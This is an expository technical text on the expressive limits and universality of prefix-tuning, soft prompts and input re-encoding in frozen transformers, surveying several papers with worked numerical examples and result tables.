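Suppose a frozen head gives one content token a weight of 0.1 and another a weight of 0.9, and the target head reverses these weights. The two heads need not differ much. Let each token have one coordinate that affects only its key and another that affects only its value. If the key coordinates are 0 and 2.2 and the query is 1, the frozen head's scores are 0 and 2.2, which give weights of about 0.1 and 0.9. Flipping the sign of the key matrix changes the scores to 0 and -2.2, which swaps the weights.

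Now let the second token have the value 0 and the first either $+1$ or $-1$, with the same value map in both heads. The query comes from the second token, so it does not depend on the sign. The frozen head outputs $\pm0.1$ and the target outputs $\pm0.9$. With a prefix, the frozen head's two outputs become

$$\alpha b+0.1\,(1-\alpha)\quad\text{and}\quad\alpha b-0.1\,(1-\alpha).$$

Since the keys and the query stay fixed, $\alpha$ and $b$ are the same in both cases. The head's two outputs are therefore at most 0.2 apart, while the target's are 1.8 apart. At least one output must miss its target by at least $0.9-0.1(1-\alpha)$, which is never below 0.8. The error is already 0.8 with no prefix, so adding one increases the error unless the prefix receives no attention.

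Choosing a different frozen head does not solve the problem if its keys and queries also do not depend on the value coordinate. Consider two targets, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.1 and 0.9, and let either token carry the $\pm1$. Any such head gives at least one of the tokens no more than half of the content's attention. When that token carries the $\pm1$, it contributes at most $\pm0.5$ to the output, but the target that gives it a weight of 0.9 requires $\pm0.9$. By the same argument, the worst error is at least 0.4. Appended coordinates and re-encoding avoid this limit because they change the keys and queries of the content itself.

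The sign survives in the frozen head's output, and a later layer could multiply $\pm0.1$ by nine. But that layer is frozen too, and different targets would need different multipliers.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same decomposition to prove a limit on a complete transformer layer, including its feed-forward network and the residual connection that adds the attention's input to its output. For a single-head layer that meets certain conditions, the paper constructs two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the layer fit exactly. The examples share their last token, $x_0$, and differ in the token before it.

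Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the attention outputs at $x_0$ in the two examples without a prompt, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the outputs that the rest of the layer would need in order to produce the right answers. The query at $x_0$ is the same in both examples, so the prompt contributes the same vector $b$ to both:

$$(1-\alpha_1)\,c_1+\alpha_1 b=g_1,\qquad(1-\alpha_2)\,c_2+\alpha_2 b=g_2.$$

The examples are chosen so that $c_1$ and $c_2$ are perpendicular to each other and to both $g_1$ and $g_2$. In the first equation, $b$ must then have a negative component along $c_1$ to cancel the $c_1$ term. In the second, nothing else points along $c_1$, so $b$ can have no component along $c_1$. No $b$ meets both conditions, even if the prompt takes different shares of attention in the two examples.

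The theorem's main conditions are that the query, key and value matrices have full rank and that the token dimension is large enough. Four dimensions are enough if the feed-forward step is invertible. Every layer the theorem covers has some pair of examples that no prompt can make it fit. The pair depends on the layer's weights, so the theorem does not give one dataset that works against every layer.

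The theorem is about exact fits, but an experiment suggests that prompts cannot produce good approximations either. Wang and colleagues built three such datasets for a randomly initialised layer with ten-dimensional tokens. Beyond a certain length, adding prompt vectors no longer reduced the error. Training the feed-forward network reduced the error almost to zero, and so did LoRA, which adds a small trainable low-rank correction to frozen weight matrices.

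Wang and colleagues have a narrower result for deeper networks. If every attention block and every feed-forward block shrinks the distances between its inputs, the whole network is invertible, so it cannot send two different inputs to the same output, whatever the prompt. Large prompt vectors can break this condition. When they trained a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, the prompt's norm kept growing until the loss levelled off.

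### Tasks seen and unseen in pretraining

Prefix-tuning still often works. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the bias selects or combines skills the model already has, and they tested this on small transformers whose pretraining they controlled.

In one experiment, they trained a model with a single layer and four heads on lists of numbers. The correct response was equally likely to be the list in ascending order, the list in descending order, every number plus one, or every number plus two, and nothing in the input indicated which. The pretrained model therefore got each task right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90 and 98 percent. Without a prefix, the activations they plotted at the last input position did not predict which task the model would perform. Each prefix moved these activations into a separate cluster, and this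 apparently determined which solution the feed-forward network produced.

New tasks gave mixed results:

| Pretraining | New task | Prefix | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% (1 vector) | 85% (all weights) |
| The four list tasks | Sort ascending, then add one | 93% (12 vectors) | not reported |
| The four list tasks | Replace each number by how often it occurs | 0% (12 vectors) | 92% (LoRA, rank 1) |
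| English to German words | English to Spanish words | 0.18% (66 vectors) | 94.8% (LoRA, rank 4) |

The sorting model had one layer and one head, and it had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning reversed this order, which no prefix can do within that head. The formula explains this experiment more directly than it explains the others, although the experiment compares a single vector with an update of every weight.

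The comparisons with LoRA are fairer in parameter count. In the counting task, both methods trained the same number of parameters. In the translation task, the prefix had 67,584 parameters and LoRA had 66,780, and the prefix trained for twice as many steps. The prefix correctly translated about ten words, all spelled the same in English and Spanish, such as "solar" and "orbital". The researchers measured accuracy on the training pairs, so the prefix failed even to memorise them.

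However, the counting task does not show that fixed attention was the obstacle. LoRA changed only the feed-forward layers and left every query and key matrix frozen, just as the prefix did. LoRA did better because it could change how the network processes each token, and so what later heads receive. Also, gradient descent may fail to find a working prefix even when one exists.

Frozen models of up to 32 layers could not do the counting task, even with prefixes of up to 100 vectors. But with the longest prefix, the 16- and 32-layer models reached about 50 percent accuracy on a related task, which keeps only the numbers that occur at least a given number of times. This task also requires counting and is not a combination of the pretraining tasks. Petrov and colleagues called the result surprising and took it as a hint that combining known skills may not fully explain what a prefix can do.

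The paper's wording became more cautious before publication. The October 2023 abstract said that soft prompts and prefixes are "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and that prompting methods "cannot learn" tasks that need new attention patterns. The conference abstract said they are "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to learn" such tasks, and the experiments support this weaker wording.

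Another argument that prompting has limits does not depend on how attention works. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor over its pretraining tasks and a prompt as evidence about which task it has been given. Evidence can steer such a predictor towards some targets, but reaching others requires changing the weights. They illustrate the theory on transformers and on LSTMs, recurrent networks that do not need attention heads. So if a prompt fails on an unfamiliar task, the formula for attention may not be the reason.

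### How a prefixed head can still be universal

A bias alone can determine the response to every user token, as it does in a small transformer from Petrov and colleagues' 2023 paper, where the bias comes from one soft-prompt vector. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and the responses to tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 should be 3, 1, 4 and 2. The prompt vector is $(0.5,\,0,\,0.75,\,0.25)$, where each entry is the response minus one, divided by four. One head copies this vector to the output position, and another adds 1 to the entry for the user's token. For token 3 the sum is $(0.5,\,0,\,1.75,\,0.25)$. Subtracting 1 from every entry and setting negative numbers to zero leaves 0.75, which the remaining layers decode as token 4. The vector works as a lookup table, so a different set of responses needs a different vector but no new attention pattern.

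*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) extended this idea from tables to continuous functions. It constructed a single head, with weights fixed in advance, that can approximate any sufficiently smooth function $f$ of one token, given a suitable prefix. The token must be a unit vector, so it lies on a sphere, where a larger dot product always means a smaller distance.

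Each prefix vector stores a point $p_k$ on the sphere and the answer $f(p_k)$. The frozen matrices give it the score $\lambda\,p_k^\top x$, so points near the token $x$ get the most weight. The same matrices give the content token a very negative score for itself, which drives $\alpha$ close to 1. The old output $t_i$ then drops out of the prefix formula, and what remains is

$$b(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda p_k^\top x}f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda p_k^\top x}}.$$

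This is an average of the stored answers, with most of the weight on the points nearest to $x$. The sharpness $\lambda$ is also part of the prefix, because it sets the length of the stored vectors, so greater accuracy requires changing the prefix but not the head.

The theorem is for spheres in at least nine dimensions, but a circle shows the mechanism. Let $f(x)=x_1^2-x_2^2$ and place the token at an angle of 20 degrees, where $f$ is 0.766. Eight evenly spaced points with $\lambda=10$ give an approximation of 0.58, and 45 points with $\lambda=50$ give 0.736. The number of vectors needed for a given accuracy can be enormous in higher dimensions.

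This is consistent with the earlier result. Relative attention over the content stays fixed, but it has almost no effect on the output because the content gets almost no weight. In the formula, $b_i$ can depend on the query, and the construction uses that dependence to compute $f$. The construction does not help with the target that swaps the weights 0.1 and 0.9, because the $\pm1$ is in one token and the query comes from the other, so $b$ is the same in both cases. With $\alpha$ near 1, the outputs would be almost identical and the worst error would rise from 0.8 to about 0.9.

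On longer sequences, a head of this kind can apply the same function to every token separately, but the published construction needs a small repair to do this. It multiplies the dot product of two content tokens by a large negative number, so pairs with a negative dot product get a large positive score and draw attention away from the prefix. Adding a constant coordinate to every content token, and penalising that coordinate instead of the dot product, would fix the problem.

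Functions that combine tokens need more layers, and Petrov and colleagues use $T+2$ layers for $T$ tokens. In the first layer, a prefixed head encodes each token separately. The second layer scales each encoding according to its position and adds the results into a single number that identifies the entire sequence, much as digits written side by side form a number from which each digit can be read. Each of the remaining $T$ layers computes the output at one position from that number, using a prefix that stores the function for that position.

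The first layer encodes the content tokens and the second adds up the encodings, both in the same way for every target. Only the second layer has to mix content tokens. The later prefixes, which act on a single number, are all that differs between targets. The network can therefore approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function without any layer changing its relative attention over the content.

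The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) summarises the result as showing that one attention head is enough for any continuous function. This is correct for functions of one token. For general functions of a sequence, the construction uses one head per layer, and the number of layers grows with the sequence's length.

In the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recounts setting out to prove a fundamental limit on prompting. The fixed attention pattern looked like the start of a proof, but a bias in early layers could still have complicated effects in later ones. Petrov therefore looked for two functions that no single transformer could compute under different prompts, found none, and then proved the opposite. Petrov reconciles the two papers by distinguishing attention among the user's tokens from their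 attention to the prompt. The first paper shows that a prefix cannot change attention among the user's tokens within a head, and the second builds its approximations from their attention to the prompt.

The universal head requires very specific weights, which Petrov and colleagues consider unlikely to arise in pretraining. They hypothesize that in real models, a prefix changes how the network processes individual tokens, while the pretrained attention patterns continue to mix them. If so, prefixes should work on new tasks that don't require mixing tokens in new ways.

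### Attention patterns in deeper layers

A prefix in one layer can change relative attention in the next. Suppose a second-layer head reads two tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 0 and 2, and the query is 1. Its attention weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If a first-layer prefix with the value 3 receives 80 percent of the first token's attention and almost none of the second's, the formula changes the tokens' vectors to 2.4 and about 2, and the second-layer attention weights become 0.60 and 0.40. The second-layer head now attends more to the first token, although neither head's parameters have changed and the formula still holds for each head's inputs.

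Petrov and colleagues noted this effect in the 2023 paper but argued that it is weaker than fine-tuning. Changing the query and key matrices can add a new interaction between two tokens' vectors. A prefix in the previous layer rescales the old interaction and adds terms that contain only one of the two vectors. But those terms also contain the factors $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$, which depend on the tokens too, so the effect is richer than a purely linear one. The reversal above comes entirely from a difference in $\alpha$ between the two tokens.

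In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that fixed attention explains why prefix-tuning does poorly on current language models. They report that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in deep models, and that longer prefixes change them more.

Both observations are compatible with the formula. A prefix multiplies the absolute weight of every content token by $1-\alpha$, which changes the attention pattern even when the ratios between content tokens stay the same. More prefix vectors usually mean a larger $\alpha$ and so a larger drop in these weights. In deeper layers the ratios can change too, because the inputs are different. To contradict the invariance, an experiment would have to show that relative attention changes in a head whose content inputs stay the same, and the LLaMA check found no such change in the first layer.

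Wang, Chen and colleagues blame a trade-off between the prefix and the input, which they derive from the same formula. Their printed definition of the prefix weights omits the input from the denominator, which would force $\alpha$ to equal 1, but their argument relies on the correct version. If all scores were equal, a prefix of 32 vectors would take half of the attention from a 32-token input and obscure much of its content. With a 10,000-token input, the same prefix would take 0.3 percent of the attention and have little effect.

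The proposed remedy moves the prefix outside the softmax. The head's output becomes $t_i+\phi(q_i)^\top M$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function of the query and $M$ is a trainable matrix. The content keeps its full weight, and the added term no longer shrinks as the input gets longer.

They tested this on three classification benchmarks, training on one example per class. With LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the accuracies were:

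| Benchmark | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| DBpedia | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| BigBench | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |

The new method also beat LoRA on all three benchmarks with a second model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Yet it has the same limitation within a head as an ordinary prefix, because it adds a term that depends only on the query and does not change attention over the content. In the example with outputs of $\pm0.1$ and targets of $\pm0.9$, it would add the same amount in both cases, so the worst error would still be at least 0.8. Fixed relative attention within a head therefore cannot be the main reason that ordinary prefixes do so badly on these benchmarks.

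## The case that almost any fixed weights will do

The constructions so far depend on specially chosen weights. Petrov and colleagues' universal head has a particular key matrix, and Hu and colleagues' two-layer module stores grid points in its weights. Two results from 2026 apply to nearly every set of weights, including random ones. Both solve linear equations to find an input that makes the frozen weights produce the desired output. Hsu and Lai's *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* puts the solution in a soft prompt, while Liu and colleagues put it in the encoding of the content tokens.

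### Turning a random head into a kernel estimator

The Nadaraya-Watson kernel estimator is a statistical method from 1964 for estimating a function from examples. Suppose someone knows the function's values $y_1,\dots,y_m$ at the points $x_1,\dots,x_m$, called support points. The estimate at a new point $x$ is an average of these values in which nearby points count more:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\left(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\tau^2\right)y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\left(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\tau^2\right)} .$$

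The bandwidth $\tau$ sets how quickly a point's influence falls with distance.

A softmax head also averages values with normalised exponential weights, so it only needs the right scores. Expanding the exponent gives

$$-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\tau^2}=\frac{x^\top x_i}{\tau^2}-\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

The last term is the same for every support point, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. The rest is a dot product with $x$ plus a number that does not depend on $x$. A head can produce such a score if its query token contains a constant coordinate.

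Hsu and Lai use a single content token, which consists of $x$, a 1 and some zeros, and place one prompt vector $p_i$ before it for each support point. Let $W=W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_h}$ be the matrix that turns a pair of tokens into a score. Write $W_x$ for the rows of $W$ that multiply $x$ and $w_1$ for the row that multiplies the 1. The head outputs one number, so the value of $p_i$ is a dot product $w_V^\top p_i$. The head then imitates the estimator if each prompt vector solves

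$$\begin{bmatrix}W_x\\ w_1^\top\\ w_V^\top\end{bmatrix}p_i=\begin{bmatrix}x_i/\tau^2\\ -\|x_i\|^2/2\tau^2+c\\ y_i\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first two lines match the score to the exponent, and the last line stores the answer.

The constant $c$ suppresses the content token's attention to itself, a term that the estimator does not have. Adding $c$ to every prompt score multiplies all the prompt's exponentials by $e^c$, which keeps their ratios the same but shrinks the content token's share of the attention roughly in proportion to $e^{-c}$.

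For example, take a head with $W_x=(1,2,0)$, $w_1=(0,1,1)$ and $w_V=(1,0,1)$. Let the function have the value 2 at the point 0 and the value 1 at the point 1, and set $\tau=0.5$ and $c=8$. The equations are:

| Support point | Stored value | Right-hand side | Prompt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (0, 8, 2) | (−4, 2, 6) |
| 1 | 1 | (4, 6, 1) | (−2, 3, 3) |

For $x=0.25$, the prompt vectors get scores of 8 and 7, and the content token's score with itself is about 1.56. The head outputs 1.729, while the exact kernel estimate is 1.731. With $c=0$, the content token would receive 78 percent of the attention and the output would be 0.58. Replacing the second prompt vector with $(-4,4,2)$ changes the function's value at 1 from 1 to −2 without changing the head.

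### Which heads qualify, and how good the approximation is

These equations have a solution for every choice of support points and values if the rows of the matrix on the left are linearly independent (the rank condition). The condition fails, for instance, if $w_V$ in the example is the sum of the other two rows. The stored value must then equal the sum of the first two entries on the right-hand side, so the designer cannot choose scores and values separately.

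Hsu and Lai show that a head with independent Gaussian weights meets the condition with probability 1. A random square key matrix is almost surely invertible, so multiplying by it keeps the query rows linearly independent. The value row comes from a separate random matrix and almost surely lies outside the span of the other rows. The result also holds when the embedding and the final readout are random.

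The proof uses square query and key matrices, but language models usually have keys much shorter than their token vectors, which limits the rank of $W$. In such a head, the condition can hold only if $x$ has fewer dimensions than a key.

The approximation improves as the prompt gets longer. Let the function satisfy $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|^\gamma$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and let the inputs lie on a smooth, bounded $d$-dimensional surface. If the support points are random and the stored values contain bounded noise, the expected squared error is at most of order

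$$m^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+d)}$$

up to a power of $\log m$. On an ordinary sphere with $\gamma=1$, this is $m^{-1/2}$. The dimension $d$ is that of the surface, even if its points have many more coordinates.

Up to logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a better worst-case rate from $m$ noisy samples. A shorter prompt may still be possible, because someone who knows the function exactly has no noise to average out. Hsu and Lai leave open whether fewer prompt vectors would suffice.

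In this theorem, the weights are fixed before the function and the accuracy are chosen. The rank condition depends only on the frozen weights, so one random head works for every function in the class, and a smaller error requires a new prompt but not a new head. The designer still has to know the frozen weights because they are the coefficients of the equations.

The mechanism is close to that of Petrov and colleagues' universal head. Support points on a unit sphere all have the same length, so the kernel weights are proportional to $e^{x_i^\top x/\tau^2}$, as in their formula with $\lambda=1/\tau^2$. Petrov and colleagues designed a head to produce these weights, whereas Hsu and Lai find prompt vectors that produce them in whatever head they are given.

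In their experiments, Hsu and Lai approximated a function on the sphere with random heads of width 256. With the constructed prompts, the heads matched the kernel estimator almost exactly. Without a prompt, training all the weights left the mean squared error near 1, because a head with only one token gives that token all its attention and so can compute only a linear function plus a constant.

When the embedding and readout were fixed and simple, prompts trained by gradient descent improved slightly faster with length than the constructed ones. When the embedding and readout were also random, training produced nothing useful. The constructed prompts still worked in that setting, so good prompts did exist. Hsu and Lai attribute the failure to attention scores too large for gradient methods.

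### One content token at a time

The theorem covers only functions of one query token, so it does not by itself show that a prompt can make the frozen head reproduce one that compares content tokens. With several content tokens, a large enough $c$ would suppress all of them, and each position would output the estimate for its own token. Such a head could not imitate head B, whose output at token 3 also depends on token 2.

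One could flatten the whole sequence into a single long token and treat the target's output as a function of it, but then something other than the head has already combined the tokens' content. Hsu and Lai's list of open extensions includes sequence-to-sequence functions, deeper networks, residual connections and layer normalisation.

### Encoding a transformer in its input embedding

Liu and colleagues keep the comparisons between content tokens and re-encode the tokens with a map $M$ chosen for the target. In their main theorem, one fixed transformer reproduces every target made only of attention layers, with a given number of layers and heads and given token and head dimensions. The output is exact for inputs of any length, and the theorem also allows a causal mask. Hu and colleagues' module, by comparison, approximates its targets and accepts only one content length.

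The one-head case needs little more than enough room in $Mx_j$ for separate copies of the data. Several layers are harder because a later layer receives averages of tokens, while $M$ acts only at the start. Liu and colleagues get around this by using the fact that multiplying tokens by a matrix before averaging them gives the same result as multiplying afterward. Suppose a layer gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75 to tokens with the values 1 and 3. The target's value matrix then multiplies the average by 2, and the next layer's query matrix multiplies the result by 3. The average is 2.5, so the query is 15. Multiplying both tokens by 6 before averaging also gives 15.

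The input can therefore contain the ingredients of every later query and key before the first layer runs. Write $R$ for frozen matrices and $V^{(\ell)}$ for the linear map that the target applies to its values in layer $\ell$. For two layers with one head each, the conditions on the queries are

$$R_Q^{(1)}M=W_Q^{(1)},\qquad R_Q^{(2)}R_V^{(1)}M=W_Q^{(2)}V^{(1)},$$

with the same conditions for the keys. The first equation and its counterpart for keys give the frozen model the target's scores in layer 1, and therefore its attention matrix. Both models then average the tokens in the same way, so the second equation makes the queries in layer 2 agree. The argument continues layer by layer for deeper models.

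Once all the attention matrices match, only the values remain. With $U$ for the frozen unembedding, which maps the final vectors to the output, the last condition is

$$U R_V^{(2)}R_V^{(1)}M=V^{(2)}V^{(1)}.$$

In Liu and colleagues' explicit one-head construction, every entry of the frozen matrices is zero or one. $M$ writes the products on the right-hand sides into separate blocks of each token. The query and key matrices always read the first block, and the value matrix moves each remaining block one place forward, so each layer has its own part of the description at the front. The layers can share the same frozen matrices even when the layers of the target they imitate all differ.

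With several heads per layer, each path through the heads multiplies information by a different product of value matrices. Two layers of two heads give four paths, because information can pass through either head in each layer. The construction reserves blocks for every path. Each head's value matrix keeps the blocks for paths through that head and sets the others to zero, so averages taken by different heads do not mix in the same block. The embedding must therefore grow with the number of paths, which each layer multiplies by its number of heads.

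The objection that $M$ is effectively a weight matrix has some merit here, because $M$ contains products of the target's matrices and so accounts for a large part of the target's computation. The frozen network contributes the softmax, the averaging and the routing. The result is perhaps best read as showing that all the learned numbers of an attention-only transformer can be moved into the first matrix.

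### Why random weights also work

The frozen matrices need not contain zeros and ones. Each matching condition multiplies $M$ by a known frozen matrix and sets the result equal to a known target matrix. Liu and colleagues stack these conditions into one linear system, which has a solution for every target if its rows are independent.

The proof that random weights almost surely give independent rows uses the determinant of a square part of the system, which is a polynomial in the frozen weights. Setting the weights to suitable zeros and ones makes the determinant 1 or −1, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere. Such a polynomial has probability zero of vanishing when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. The independence of the rows does not depend on the target, so the same random draw works for every target.

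"Almost any" excludes an exceptional set of weights for which the result fails, such as all weights equal to zero. Training does not draw weights from a continuous distribution independently of everything else, so the theorem does not guarantee that a particular trained network qualifies. One could check by computing the rank of the system. Even a network that passes may be close to failing, in which case solving for $M$ would greatly amplify rounding errors.

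### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

Practical transformers also contain residual connections, feed-forward layers and normalisation. Liu and colleagues include the residual connection in the proof by treating it as an extra head in which every token attends only to itself and passes on its vector unchanged. This adds more paths but doesn't make the proof harder.

Feed-forward layers are harder because they are nonlinear, so a product of matrices cannot pass through them in advance. The proof handles gated layers, including SwiGLU, which is common in recent language models. Each neuron in such a layer computes $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are linear functions of the token and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, then multiplies an output vector by this number and adds it to the layer's output.

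In the frozen layer the output vectors cannot change. Suppose the target neuron has the output vector $(3,-1)$, while two frozen neurons have $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Liu and colleagues choose the encoding so that both frozen neurons receive the target's $g$, but receive $3u$ and $-u$ in place of $u$. Together they produce

$$\sigma(g)\,3u\,(1,0)+\sigma(g)(-u)(0,1)=\sigma(g)\,u\,(3,-1),$$

which is exactly the target neuron's contribution. A block of frozen neurons thus replaces each target neuron, and the adjustable coefficients go into the part of the neuron that is linear. A feed-forward layer without a gate has no such part, and the proof does not cover it. Nor does it cover bias terms.

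### The obstacle of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then usually applies a learned scale and bias to each coordinate. Suppose the target normalises the token $(1,3)$. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the result is $(-1,1)$ before the learned adjustments. If the frozen model stores the same token with two extra coordinates as $(1,3,8,0)$, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 3.08. The first two coordinates then become about $-0.65$ and $0$ instead of $-1$ and $1$.

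A fixed correction cannot undo normalisation in general, because the mean and standard deviation change with the content. Liu and colleagues' proof requires a fixed linear relation between the frozen model's vectors and the target's, which normalisation breaks.

Exact emulation of every target is impossible for models that normalise the output of each block. If the input is zero, then $M$ times the input is also zero, so the frozen model gives the same output for every $M$, but targets with different learned biases give different outputs. A target's learned scale can also be arbitrarily large, while the frozen normalisation and unembedding keep the frozen model's output below a fixed bound. Liu and colleagues conclude that an extension would have to restrict these learned parameters or allow some trainable parameters outside the embedding. Neither argument rules out good approximations for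 a more limited class of targets.

### What training finds in random transformers

The random-weight theorem followed an experimental discovery. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the inner layers of randomly initialised transformers and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. Models with two layers and a width of 1,024 reached 100 percent accuracy on all four of their algorithmic tasks. Further runs trained only one end of the network:

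| Task | Both ends | Embeddings only | Unembedding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199, unseen pairs | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The embeddings-only column is the closest match to re-encoding in the theorem, because the unembedding stays frozen in both. In this column, the model succeeds on three of the four tasks. On modular addition, it fitted only 68.3 percent of the training pairs, so it failed even on the training data. Parenthesis balancing is weak evidence that re-encoding helps, since a trained readout of random features already gets 92.3 percent.

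Unlike the networks in the theorem, these have layer normalisation, ordinary feed-forward layers and trained position embeddings. Still, the trained models developed recognisable attention patterns. In the marker task, one layer linked each value to its marker and the next used that link to find the requested value, much as in fully trained models.

Storing arbitrary facts was much harder. Zhong and Andreas trained models of width 128 to memorise a random table that assigned a number to each pair of numbers. Fully trained models memorised 80.5 percent of the entries, while random models with only their input and output layers trained memorised 4.5 percent. The random models had fewer trainable parameters, but that does not explain the whole gap, because they also stored less per trainable parameter, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

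On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained model of width 32. The random model wrote mostly grammatical sentences that often made little sense. Random models with two layers did better than those with four.

Zhong and Andreas also tested emulation directly. They generated small random transformers as targets and trained only the input and output layers of other random transformers to reproduce the targets' output distributions. This worked only for targets much narrower or shallower than the frozen model, and the error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. The trend is consistent with Liu and colleagues' theorem, which requires a frozen model much wider than its target. Zhong and Andreas attribute their results to subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings confine the computation to a few dimensions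 where the random network already does something useful.

Liu and colleagues then trained their own universal transformers. They compared the explicit construction of zeros and ones, called sparse below, with random frozen weights and with a fully trained model. The induction tasks require repeated lookups, called hops. Each hop finds the last earlier occurrence of the current character and returns the character after it. In the string "bcaba", one hop from the final "a" gives "b", and a second hop from that "b" gives "c". Guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

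| Task | Attention only: sparse | Random | Fully trained | With residuals and normalisation: sparse | Random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| 1 hop | 30.2% | 29.4% | 8.4% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 2 hops | 33.2% | 30.5% | 51.8% | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 39.2% | 32.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 92.6% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 39.4% | 35.2% | 95.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

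The theorem applies to the attention-only models, which did poorly on every induction task. The frozen models that did well contained layer normalisation, and the proof fails when it is included. Residual connections alone were not enough, raising the sparse model to 53.8 percent and the random one to 54.3 percent on two hops.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to difficulty in training rather than a lack of capacity. This is plausible, since even the fully trained attention-only model did worse than guessing on one hop. But normalisation also changes which functions a frozen network can compute, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers also trained both the embedding and the unembedding, whereas the theorem keeps the unembedding fixed. The experiments therefore support the broader idea that frozen attention can serve many tasks more than they test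 the theorem.

Deeper random models may perform worse partly because random layers make token vectors increasingly alike. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, connect this collapse to both the worse performance and subspace selection. They also tried freezing only the query and key matrices at random values and training everything else. Every layer could then re-encode the tokens for the next layer's frozen queries and keys, whereas an embedding can do this only once.

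Models with random, untrained query and key matrices came close to fully trained ones. They reached 96.7 percent accuracy on a multi-hop induction task, against nearly 100 percent for full training, and a log perplexity of 3.07 on Wikipedia text, against 2.78 (lower is better). When Dong and colleagues instead replaced the attention weights with random numbers that did not depend on the tokens, accuracy on the induction task fell to 48.6 percent and log perplexity rose to 3.73. Random query and key matrices work much better because training the rest of the network can still change which tokens attend to each other.

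## Whether one head is enough depends on where the prompt enters

The theorems behind the three positions are compatible, and an example small enough to check by hand shows why. None of the papers works through this example. Each content token is a single number $x_j$, which both heads use as the value, and there is no feed-forward layer, normalisation or scaling. The frozen head gives a pair of tokens the score $x_ix_j$, so it attends most to tokens that resemble the query. The target head gives the pair the score $-x_ix_j$, so it attends most to tokens that differ from the query.

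The content consists of the tokens $+1$ and $-1$, followed by a third token $q$ that supplies the query and can also be $+1$ or $-1$. (The query needs a position of its own. With only two tokens, each query would also be one of the tokens under comparison, and purely positional terms could then reverse the preference in both orders.)

The log-odds of two attention weights, the logarithm of their ratio, equal the difference between their scores. For $+1$ against $-1$, the log-odds are $2q$ in the frozen head and $-2q$ in the target. The contrast is the log-odds at $q=+1$ minus the log-odds at $q=-1$, and it measures how much the log-odds change with the query. A prompt has to change the contrast from 4, its value in the frozen head, to $-4$, its value in the target.

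### What a prompt can add to a score

Extra tokens do not change relative attention over the content, so the contrast stays at 4. This follows from the prefix formula, which *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) also derives.

Appended coordinates do reach the content scores. Suppose every token becomes $(x_j,w)$, where $w$ describes the target. A head's score is a product of two linear functions, one of the query's token and one of the key's token, so any frozen head gives

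$$s_{ij}=m\,x_ix_j+a(w)\,x_i+b(w)\,x_j+c(w).$$

The frozen matrices determine $m$, so it does not depend on $w$. In the example, $m=1$. The terms $a(w)x_i$ and $c(w)$ are the same for every key and cancel, which leaves log-odds of $2q+2b(w)$. The prompt can make the head prefer $+1$ or $-1$ overall, but it adds the same bias for both queries, so the contrast is still 4.

Hu and colleagues' input also contains a position code and a copy of $w$ multiplied by the token's position, so the functions $a$, $b$ and $c$ can vary with position and $a$ no longer cancels. With $+1$ in position 1 and $-1$ in position 2, the contrast becomes $4+2(a_1-a_2)$. A prompt with $a_1-a_2=-4$ makes it $-4$, as required. For example, the key could be $x_j$ plus the position-scaled copy of $w$, with positions counted from zero and $w=4$.

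But the same prompt also has to work when the two tokens swap places, and the contrast is then $4-2(a_1-a_2)$, which is 12. The contrasts for the two orders average 4 whatever the prompt, while the target has $-4$ in both. No prompt can match the target, because the positional terms can favour a place in the sequence but can't make the preference follow the content.

| Input to the frozen head | Log-odds at $q=+1$ | Log-odds at $q=-1$ | Contrast |
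|---|---|---|---|
| Content alone | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Extra tokens | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Constant appended, with $b(w)=-1$ | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Position-scaled copies, $+1$ first | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Same prompt, $-1$ first | 6 | −6 | 12 |
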